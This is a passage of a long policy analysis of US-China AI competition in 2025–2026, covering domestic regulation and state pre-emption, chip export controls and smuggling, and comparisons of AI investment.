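Abiri's title alludes to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that two nuclear powers could each destroy the other. He argues that American advocates cite Chinese competition as a reason to remove safeguards, while Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest between great powers and relax rules that might slow deployment. Each country's deregulation then gives the other a reason to deregulate. If he is right, the policy that premise 3 supports helps make the premise true.

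The evidence is better for the American half, because American companies and politicians have made the argument openly in hearings and submissions. China's internal debates are secret, so, as Abiri acknowledges, scholars have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and rule changes. Beijing might have softened its 2023 measures to help its economy even without an American rival.

Someone who accepts all of this could still oppose regulating alone, because a stricter American law would not oblige China to do the same. But that is a reason to seek reciprocal rules, not to abandon regulation. Abiri points out that the race also makes reciprocal rules harder to agree on, since each government is reluctant to accept binding limits that might restrain it more than its rival.

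### The 2023 argument from a wide gap

When the American lead looked large, supporters of regulation cited it too, arguing that it gave the United States time to regulate. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued that regulating AI would not set the United States back. They reported that Chinese researchers believed their country's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and argued that Chinese developers depended heavily on research from abroad.

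This estimate was within the range that experts in Washington accepted. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some had put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The estimate now looks too high, since the lag never exceeds 14 months in Epoch AI's later series.

A narrower gap removes one reason to think that a country can regulate AI without losing its lead, but it doesn't prove that regulation would end that lead. If a rule delays progress by two weeks, a country would stay ahead whether its lead was six months or three years. The claim that Chinese developers rely on foreign research could also still support regulation because, if it is true, an American slowdown would slow them too. But supporters of regulation who relied only on the wide gap would now need a new argument, and Abiri offers one that starts from the narrow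 gap. He argues that leads in AI don't last, so they aren't worth giving up safety rules for.

Opponents of regulation have been more consistent. In 2023, when the American lead was still wide, a technology trade group told the Senate that excessive regulation would "undermine" American leadership and help authoritarian countries. Three years later, Sacks reached a similar conclusion from a narrow lead. If both a wide lead and a narrow one count against regulation, the argument depends little on the size of the lead.

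Dario Amodei moved towards restraint as the gap shrank. In July 2023 he told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In September 2026 he proposed that the leading companies slow down, but by no more than their lead. The two positions are compatible, since that limit is meant to keep the democracies from falling behind. But the shrinking gap cannot be why he began to advocate a slowdown, because by his own reasoning a smaller lead left less room for one.

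### Whether losing the lead would be worse

Premise 4 compares two harms, but its supporters usually describe only one. OpenAI warned in its submission of "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built under the Chinese Communist Party. Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that authoritarian governments had used AI for military purposes, surveillance and propaganda. These concerns are serious, especially if a lead in AI could become a lasting military advantage. The harm would probably be much smaller if China were only a few months ahead for a while and both countries were using models of similar strength.

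The harm that regulation is meant to prevent can also be very large. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight. Abiri argues that removing safeguards makes a country less secure against such dangers, because a powerful model can help the country's enemies as well as its own armed forces.

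A narrow gap weakens one common reason for domestic regulation, which is to prevent deliberate misuse. Suppose an American law stops companies from releasing models that help with cyberattacks. If a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model with the same ability six months later, and without effective safeguards, attackers can use that one instead. The American law might therefore delay misuse by only a few months. That delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to fix the flaws that the models could exploit.

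This objection is much weaker against rules meant to prevent accidents. If an American company loses control of one of its systems, the accident is just as harmful whether or not a similar Chinese system exists. The leading developer will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and until others catch up, only its precautions matter. A government worried mainly about misuse and one worried mainly about loss of control could therefore accept the same estimate of the gap and still disagree about regulation.

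### The fight over state laws

The argument has been more effective with the executive branch than with Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senators had heard the argument many times by then, including from Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" that America had to "outrace" China in innovation rather than copy European regulation.

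PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* reports that a second attempt to attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill also failed. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order can't override a state law as an act of Congress can. National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI had conceded this in a footnote to its submission, which states that pre-emption "will require an act of Congress".

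In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for such an act. Its framework said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children. Sacks defended it, saying state laws would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The detailed June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", using the speed of progress, which others cite as a reason to hold back regulation, to argue for letting states act.

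Obernolte and Trahan introduced a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers, but only in three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. That month, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the agency had no power to override state law.

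States continued to legislate, though not always as strictly as before. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked for a veto. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law while facing suits from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". No court had ruled on the suits, so federal pressure may have helped weaken the law without a finding that Colorado had exceeded its powers.

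November's midterm elections made broad pre-emption much less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Trahan began to rework the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still set stricter rules. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

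## The argument over chip export controls

The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is also used as evidence in the debate over American export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. When DeepSeek's R1 came close to the best American models in January 2025, some analysts concluded that the controls had failed and that Washington should loosen them. Others accepted the same scores but concluded that restricted chips were getting through and that Washington should tighten the controls.

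### Rules that kept changing

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In October 2022 it began using export controls to target AI directly. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), larger training runs had been producing better models, so officials expected that a country short of advanced chips would struggle to keep up.

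Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed within the new limits. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), one of them, the H800, matched the performance of the restricted H100. The Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the chip until October 2023.

| Nvidia chip | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| H100 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
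| H20 | Legal until April 2025 and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | Open to approved buyers since the decision of December 2025 |
| Blackwell generation (B300, GB300) | Banned |

The rules on Chinese purchases outside China changed too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the diffusion rule. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect, without replacing it (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). David Feith, who had worked on technology at Trump's National Security Council, told a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that this had apparently allowed subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore to buy Blackwell chips that their parent companies in China still could not. The Commerce Department issued guidance against such sales on 31 May 2026.

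Trump announced the H200 decision after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips* reports that the American government was to receive 25% of the sales. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule set up case-by-case licensing. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped.

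### The case for tightening

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important". Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his view that DeepSeek had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older. He and others make an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

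1. Computing power largely determines how capable a country's AI is and how many people can use it.
2. Chinese developers came close by using chips that the controls had missed.
3. Their shortage will get worse as those chips age, provided that Washington closes the loopholes.
4. Washington should therefore close them.

RAND's commentary provides much of the evidence for the second premise. DeepSeek had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls, and it says it trained its V3 model on H800s. If the Commerce Department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. News of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, came out in July 2024, five months before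 the ban, so Chinese companies had time to stockpile it.

For the third premise, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) points out that the legal limit stays at roughly the level of the H100 while new chips keep getting better, so the limit bars more computing power every year. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the US figure of 6.89 million. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output, measured in computing power, will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

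These figures are good evidence that China cannot yet replace American chips. They are weaker evidence about Chinese models, because Chinese companies have trained many of their models on imported chips.

### The case for loosening

One argument for loosening export controls is that they reduce Nvidia's sales and give Chinese customers who cannot buy American chips a reason to build an industry that doesn't need them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that one restriction would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in a single quarter, and a warning from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Chinese companies will "design out" American components. But lost sales have not obviously held back American research. The paper also cites another CSIS study, of thirty firms, that found no harm to innovation.

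Feith replies that American companies also compete in cloud services, models and applications, so selling more chips to China could help Chinese companies win those markets, including in third countries. He also sees no conflict between export controls and light regulation at home, since a government can leave its companies free to innovate without letting them arm a rival.

A stronger criticism of the controls is that they made Chinese developers better. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that they "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers short of computing power learn to use it more efficiently. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* takes a middle position. It argues that controls "cannot kill innovation" and should become more targeted, but predicts that chip shortages will stop Chinese companies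 from serving customers around the world.

RAND answers that every AI company works on efficiency, and that a shortage of chips also limits the experiments engineers use to find better methods. If scarcity produced better research, the leaders in AI would be small startups. This is persuasive against the claim that less computing power is better overall, but it doesn't rule out that efficiency gains made up for part of the loss caused by the controls.

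*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) calls hardware controls futile because Chinese companies still obtain restricted chips and have trained leading models on weaker chips that the rules allow. The paper examines Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, among others, and shows how published code can reveal which chips a company used. However, better enforcement could still hurt companies that rely on smuggled chips. Only the training of leading models on permitted chips suggests that even perfect enforcement would achieve little, and RAND would answer that the limits were too generous.

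### The missing counterfactual

At a House hearing in April 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS asked where China's industry would be "if U.S. policy had been different", according to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*. To know what the controls did, we would have to compare the lag we observe with the lag there would have been without them:

effect of controls = observed lag − lag without controls

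Epoch AI's index put China's average lag behind the United States at about seven months, but benchmark scores can't show how export controls affected that lag, because the effect depends on what the lag would have been without them. If it would have been three months, the controls added four. If it would have been seven, they had no effect. If it would have been ten, because Chinese developers with plenty of chips would have been less inventive, the controls shortened the US lead by three months.

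The AI Frontiers assessment can reasonably estimate how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without export controls, because it starts from a specific sale that did not happen. In 2019, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the kind that prints the finest circuits. With that machine and others like it, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Instead, the American commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China had legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024.

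For models, the same assessment concludes that the controls have "not seriously slowed" Chinese progress, mainly because Chinese and American benchmark scores are close. This inference is much weaker, because the scores could be close either if the controls had done nothing or if they had slowed Chinese developers who would otherwise have been ahead.

### Delays and old stocks

A chip rule affects models only after companies have used up the chips they already have, or found them too weak. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the October 2023 rules banned exports of the H800 chips it said it had used. V3 and R1 are therefore weak evidence of what those rules do. Rules on chipmaking machines take longer to affect models because they affect factories first.

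This defence had become less convincing by July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out 33 months after the October 2023 rules. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a stockpile equal to one quarter's global sales at the start of 2024 would equal only a tenth of a quarter's sales by mid-2026. Old stocks therefore can't explain much of K3, and Moonshot must have relied more on newer chips, legal or not, or on better methods.

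### How many chips does China have?

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary widely, partly because they count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. It counted weak chips the same as strong ones and left out smuggled chips. Feith's ratio of roughly 50 or 100 to one covers only what each country's companies produce in a year.

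Chinese secrecy adds to the uncertainty. The database of known systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10% to 20% of China's estimated computing performance.

National totals may also be the wrong measure. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. It estimated that China could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips, and perhaps clusters several times larger. But it predicted that concentrating chips in this way would fail by 2030, when a single model might need millions.

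Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. That figure is the median, and the 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. To compare different chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

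Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. In written testimony, Allen described smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines to deceive inspectors.

A rough calculation shows how much smuggling could matter. Suppose China's computing power doubles every nine months, the pace Epoch AI finds for new capacity worldwide. Losing a third of it would then set China back by a little over five months. The setback would be about three months under Epoch AI's low estimate for smuggling and about 11 under its high one. These are months of hardware growth, and nobody knows how many months of model progress they correspond to. But the range is as large as the Chinese lag itself, so claims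 about what the controls achieved depend heavily on the amount of smuggling, which smugglers try to hide.

### What Chinese companies say and pay

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to CyberScoop, he also said that even the best Chinese developers needed about twice as much computing power as Western ones to get the same result. Supporters of controls quote him often. His statements are good evidence that the controls hinder Chinese developers, though executives who want more chips have a reason to complain. The statements also don't measure how much the controls delay Chinese AI development.

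Prices are harder to dismiss. In August 2026 Moonshot signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips at about four and a half times the American rate, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. A company that pays that much probably has no good substitute. But this is only one deal, and part of the price may compensate the supplier for legal risk.

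Other evidence fits a shortage less well. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle. It suggests that state-owned companies bought many of them and ran their data centres badly, so good laboratories could be short of chips while other owners had too many. China also failed to take delivery of the H200s. Feith suggests that Beijing may want its companies to depend on Huawei, or that some buyers were waiting for Blackwell chips or already getting better ones by other routes.

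### Training a model and serving it

A laboratory needs chips to train a model and more chips to run it for users. Benchmarks measure the trained model and show almost nothing about how many people its developer can serve.

Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how a shortage of chips affected Moonshot in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 beat American rivals on some tests, but within days the company acknowledged complaints that the service was extremely slow. DeepSeek also had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1. Publishing a model's weights partly gets around the problem, because foreign hosting companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can run the model instead.

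So the controls may have done more to limit the use of Chinese AI than its quality. An official who worries about Chinese companies winning customers abroad would see that as a success even with no gap on benchmarks, but it would matter much less to one who worries about a single very capable military or hacking system. Limiting use can also limit quality because, as RAND points out, a company that can run its models at scale can use their outputs to train the next ones.

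### Studies of the effect

Researchers have measured several effects of export controls, but not the disputed effect on AI progress. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) analyses the gap in chip performance that the controls could create. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares changes in the finances of restricted firms with those of other firms over the same period, using a difference-in-differences design. Neither the performance gap nor the financial changes can be converted into months of AI progress.

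*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the argument about efficiency. It counted how often developers forked open-source projects related to language models, meaning they copied the code to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project linked to China and by 0.012 per project linked to the United States. The difference was largest around export controls. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

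This supports the claim that Chinese developers adapted, but not the claim that they ended up further ahead than they would have been without the controls, because forks indicate activity and don't measure how capable anyone's model became. The comparison also assumes that activity in the two countries would otherwise have moved together, but Chinese open models were growing quickly after 2022 for other reasons too. Jin and colleagues claim only an association.

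### The chips behind Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked like strong evidence that a company could approach the frontier without the best hardware. The White House disputed this on 22 July 2026, six days after the model's release. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports the accusation that Moonshot improperly used Nvidia chips and distilled an American model. According to 段's *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely" to train AI models. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded when that article appeared.

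Kratsios did not say how many chips Moonshot had or how much of K3's training used them. The B300 contracts don't show this either, because Moonshot signed them in August, after K3 was out. They also cover only 32 servers, which would hold 256 chips at the usual eight per server.

If the accusation is true, K3 is better evidence that Chinese developers can get advanced chips than that they can do without them. Supporters of tighter controls could then explain K3's scores, but they would also have to explain why a fourth year of controls had not stopped a well-known company from using Blackwell chips. DeepSeek faced a similar accusation in December 2025, when The Information reported that it was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence and called such smuggling "far-fetched".

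### The bills of late 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills that Congress was considering at the time.

- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips and give Congress more oversight of exports.
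- The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that chips sent abroad would need location tracking or a similar safeguard.
- The Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

The details were still changing. Lau and colleagues describe a draft of the Overwatch Act with a permanent ban, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips. Negotiators also softened the Match Act so that companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML could still service restricted machines in China with American permission. The last committee chairman who had to approve the bills agreed on 3 December to attach them to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

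This momentum came largely from a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing restricted chips to China, rather than from any new measurement of the gap. A year earlier, when Chinese models were similarly close, Nvidia had helped get a weaker provision removed from the same annual bill.

### What would count against each side

Supporters of tighter controls have made some predictions that could prove wrong. If Huawei's share of computing power rose over the next few years instead of falling to 2% of Nvidia's, that would weaken their third premise. A Chinese model near the frontier would also count against them if auditors could confirm that its developer had trained it on Chinese chips and could serve it to large numbers of users. A narrow gap alone will not persuade them, since they can attribute it to leaks, so a wide gap should not count as proof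 of success either. *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that without an agreed measure of success, analysts alternately praise and condemn the controls.

People who think that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient should expect extra chips to help them only a little. The H200 approvals could have tested this. If Chinese companies had received several hundred thousand better chips and then gained on the American frontier much faster than before, that would have shown that the controls had been holding them back. A lag that grew as older chips wore out would also suggest that the controls slow them down. K3 may turn out to be early evidence that the controls matter. If Moonshot did train it on Blackwell chips, the Chinese model that came closest to the frontier was made by a developer that had escaped the shortage.

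## The argument over investment

According to Stanford HAI's annual report of April 2026, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, yet the two countries' best models had nearly equal Arena scores. Commentators quickly put these two comparisons side by side. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) asked whether the money was sustaining America's lead or China had found a way to compete without it.

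Some people conclude that the United States should spend more because its rival is so close, while others conclude that the spending achieves little because the rival came close with a fraction of it. Both groups wrongly treat the investment totals as what the two scores cost to achieve.

### What the investment figures count

Stanford HAI uses data from the company Quid on venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The figures leave out acquisitions, share offerings, most government money, and what large companies spend on AI from their own revenue.

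The last omission matters a lot here because the Chinese model in the comparison came from ByteDance, which owns TikTok and can pay for AI research out of its other businesses. The American model came from Anthropic, a startup that raised $13 billion in one round in September 2025, more than Stanford HAI counted for all of China that year. The figures therefore include much of the money behind the American model and probably little of that behind the Chinese one. They also leave out what Google spends on its own models, so the American total is too low as well.

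Private investment figures also leave out state funding. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest both for profit and to serve official priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than all the private Chinese investment it counts since 2013. American public spending on AI grants and contracts was about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's policy chapter.

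| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6bn | $1.5bn | 111 to 1 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 to 1 |
| Private investment in all AI, 2013–25 | $757.3bn | $131.8bn | 5.7 to 1 |
| The same, plus the public money above | $777.7bn | $315.8bn | 2.5 to 1 |

The last row is a rough sum, because the periods differ and some state money may appear in the private totals. The first row covers the companies closest to the Arena comparison, but it is probably the least believable. It is more likely that Quid's method misses most Chinese spending on language models than that China built all its models for so little.

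The funding and the model comparisons also come from different periods. Companies raised the money in 2025, but the models that Arena voters compared in March 2026 depended heavily on earlier spending. Much of the 2025 money will pay for later models. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle, for example, doesn't start until 2027.

Dollar totals also ignore differences in prices. Suppose Chinese AI researchers earn half as much as American ones, while Chinese companies pay four and a half times as much for advanced chips, as Moonshot did in one rental deal. A Chinese company that split $1 billion evenly between staff and chips would get $1.1 billion worth at American prices. If it spent 80% on chips, it would get less than $0.6 billion worth. The wage figure is invented, but the example shows that adjusting for prices could make China's real spending look either larger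 or smaller.

### What the scores leave out

Finding a method costs more than copying it. Suppose an American laboratory tests ten ideas at $50 million each and one works. A Chinese laboratory that learns which one worked can skip the other nine and reach the same score for a tenth of the money. The $450 million spent on the nine failed ideas wasn't wasted, since nobody knew beforehand which idea would work, but it didn't give the American laboratory a lasting advantage.

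Chinese developers have learned from American work by reading published research and, according to American officials, by distilling American models. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), by an analyst at the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, points out that DeepSeek's V3 uses the transformer, a model design that Google researchers published. American developers now learn from Chinese work too, because Chinese companies also publish their methods and weights.

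Scores also don't measure the capacity to serve users. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing power in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, more than the Chinese investment total. Some of that paid for running models for customers, which brings in revenue but doesn't raise a model's Arena rating.

### What another billion buys

The comparison can lead people to divide each country's score by its spending, which gives the average score per dollar. Anyone deciding whether to spend more needs to know the marginal effect, which is what the next billion dollars would change.

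The two can be very different. Suppose every doubling of investment adds the same number of Arena points, b, in both countries. The gap is then

gap = b × log₂(American investment / Chinese investment)

A ratio of 23 is about 4.5 doublings, so a gap of 39 points makes b about 8.6 points per doubling. On this curve, another billion in spending would add 0.04 points to the American score and almost a full point to the Chinese one. This is the most literal form of the argument that American spending buys little.

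The calculation assumes that each country's score depends only on its own spending. If Chinese developers build on American discoveries, American spending raises both scores. Another billion dollars of American investment could then improve the best models considerably while hardly changing the gap, which would help a hospital that wants a better model but not a government that wants a wider lead. If the United States cut its investment to $12.4 billion, Chinese developers would also have less to copy, so the two countries would not necessarily be level.

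Advocates of more spending have a similar problem. A narrow gap shows that past investment, however large, did not produce a wide one, so they need a reason to expect that further spending would.

Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes a phase of "diminishing technological dividends". Diminishing returns would mean that each extra dollar improves models less than it used to. Similar scores in two countries at one date are no evidence of that, and the change over time points slightly the other way. American private investment went from about 12 times China's in 2024 to 23 times in 2025, and the American lead on Arena grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Two dates are far too few to show that the money caused the larger lead, but they give some reason to doubt the claim that it had no effect.

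### Public research and the DeepSeek hearing

On 8 April 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Almost everyone agreed that China had come close to the United States in AI, but they disagreed about what the federal government should fund.

The Democrats used the gap to defend public research. Stevens (2025), the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that China was "only months behind" and attacked a rumoured two-thirds cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Lofgren (2025), her counterpart on the full committee, said that the NSF had been on track to spend about $750 million on AI research in a year. She cited Andrew Barto as an example of what such money can do. His early work, funded by the NSF, helped found reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that AI companies now rely on.

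Barto's career is good evidence that public research can produce enormous benefits. But those benefits took decades to arrive, so his example gives little reason to think such research would help with a lag of several months. Published research is also available in China. The argument for public research is stronger when it rests on training people rather than producing papers, because researchers who train in the United States may stay there. The Next Web reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017, a decline that private spending on data centres will not fix.

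Some Republicans also wanted public money for research. Hendrix and Lennett's *Transcript* (2025) shows the subcommittee's chairman, Jay Obernolte, promoting a bill to establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers computing power and data. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, also asked for the NAIRR and more funding for basic AI research.

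Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was "stunned" by China's progress but called for lighter regulation rather than "costly and poorly targeted industrial policy gimmicks." Brian Babin, the Republican who chaired the full committee, warned against subsidies that distort markets. Patrick's headline, *US must boost AI funding to vie with China*, describes only part of what the House heard.

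The disagreement is about whether public money pays for things that companies would not. American public spending on AI was about $5.9 billion in 2024, or 2% of the following year's private investment. Doubling it would barely change the national total, but it could still matter if the money pays for work that companies neglect. Fist suggested research into how models work internally and how to detect hidden sabotage, which he said companies put less effort into than commercial uses.

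Since then, the government has mostly moved research money towards AI instead of adding to it. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Scientific American reports that he also expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. In July, days after Kimi K3's release, the White House announced a plan to put AI at the centre of roughly $200 billion of federal research and development, as Bennett and Hudgins reported in *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*. When the government moves money this way, each additional billion for AI leaves a billion less for other research.

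### Support for American open-weight models

The case for public support looks stronger where American spending is low. In August 2025, Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for at least one American laboratory to train open models with 10,000 or more leading chips. The article counted five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American one, while the United States relied on Meta. Models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of new language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and the share adapted from Meta's Llama had fallen from almost half to 15%.

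*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Nathan Lambert, who started the campaign, estimated that access to 10,000 chips would cost at least $100 million, according to Slashdot. That is about 0.03% of American private AI investment in 2025, which was 23 times China's. The United States could therefore outspend China overall while spending very little on open models.

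Investors had a reason to neglect open models. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) notes that a company with a closed model can charge for every query, while the developer of an open one has a harder time making money. Much of an open model's benefit goes to researchers and businesses that pay the developer nothing, which is a standard argument for subsidy. By July 2026, however, investors were funding open-model developers. Thinking Machines, a startup led by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, had released an open-weight model, and Reflection AI was worth $25 billion before releasing anything. A subsidy might now pay for models that investors would fund anyway.

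Fist proposed prizes for American developers who publish their models, so that the government would pay only for successes. He also wanted NAIRR to host American open models cheaply for startups and researchers. Interconnects supports NAIRR but doubts that a programme spread across many researchers can produce a leading model, which needs a lot of computing power in one place. A more modest House bill, introduced in August 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to support the adoption and use of American open models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). This could help existing models spread but would not pay for a better one.

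With open models, winning users can also conflict with keeping a lead over China. If an American company publishes a strong model, it may win users from Qwen, but Chinese developers can download it too. Fist's testimony cites a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a military model on Llama. Subsidies could therefore increase the American share of open models while narrowing the gap between the countries. Someone might accept a narrower gap for the sake of security. Fist warns that a model can contain hidden backdoors that nobody can reliably detect, which is a reason to want a trusted alternative to Chinese models regardless of benchmark scores.

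Other supporters don't mention the gap. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 200 organisations eight days after K3's release, asks for wider access to computing power, public investment in shared datasets and tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. It never names China. Its arguments about lower costs, competition and customers' control over their own systems would apply even if the American lead were several years. Many signatories have their own interest in open models because they sell chips, cloud services or software that runs on them. Axios had quoted the investor Bill Gurley as saying that nearly everyone in AI had reason to want open models except Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI signed the letter three days later, but Anthropic did not.

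### Investors and the data centres

Investors cited DeepSeek and K3 to question the building of data centres. They reasoned that if a cheap Chinese model can do most of what customers need, customers will switch or demand lower prices, and American companies will earn too little to pay for the hardware. Bennett and Hudgins quote Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, who said that American businesses were desperate to cut their AI costs and that some, including Airbnb, already relied on Chinese models.

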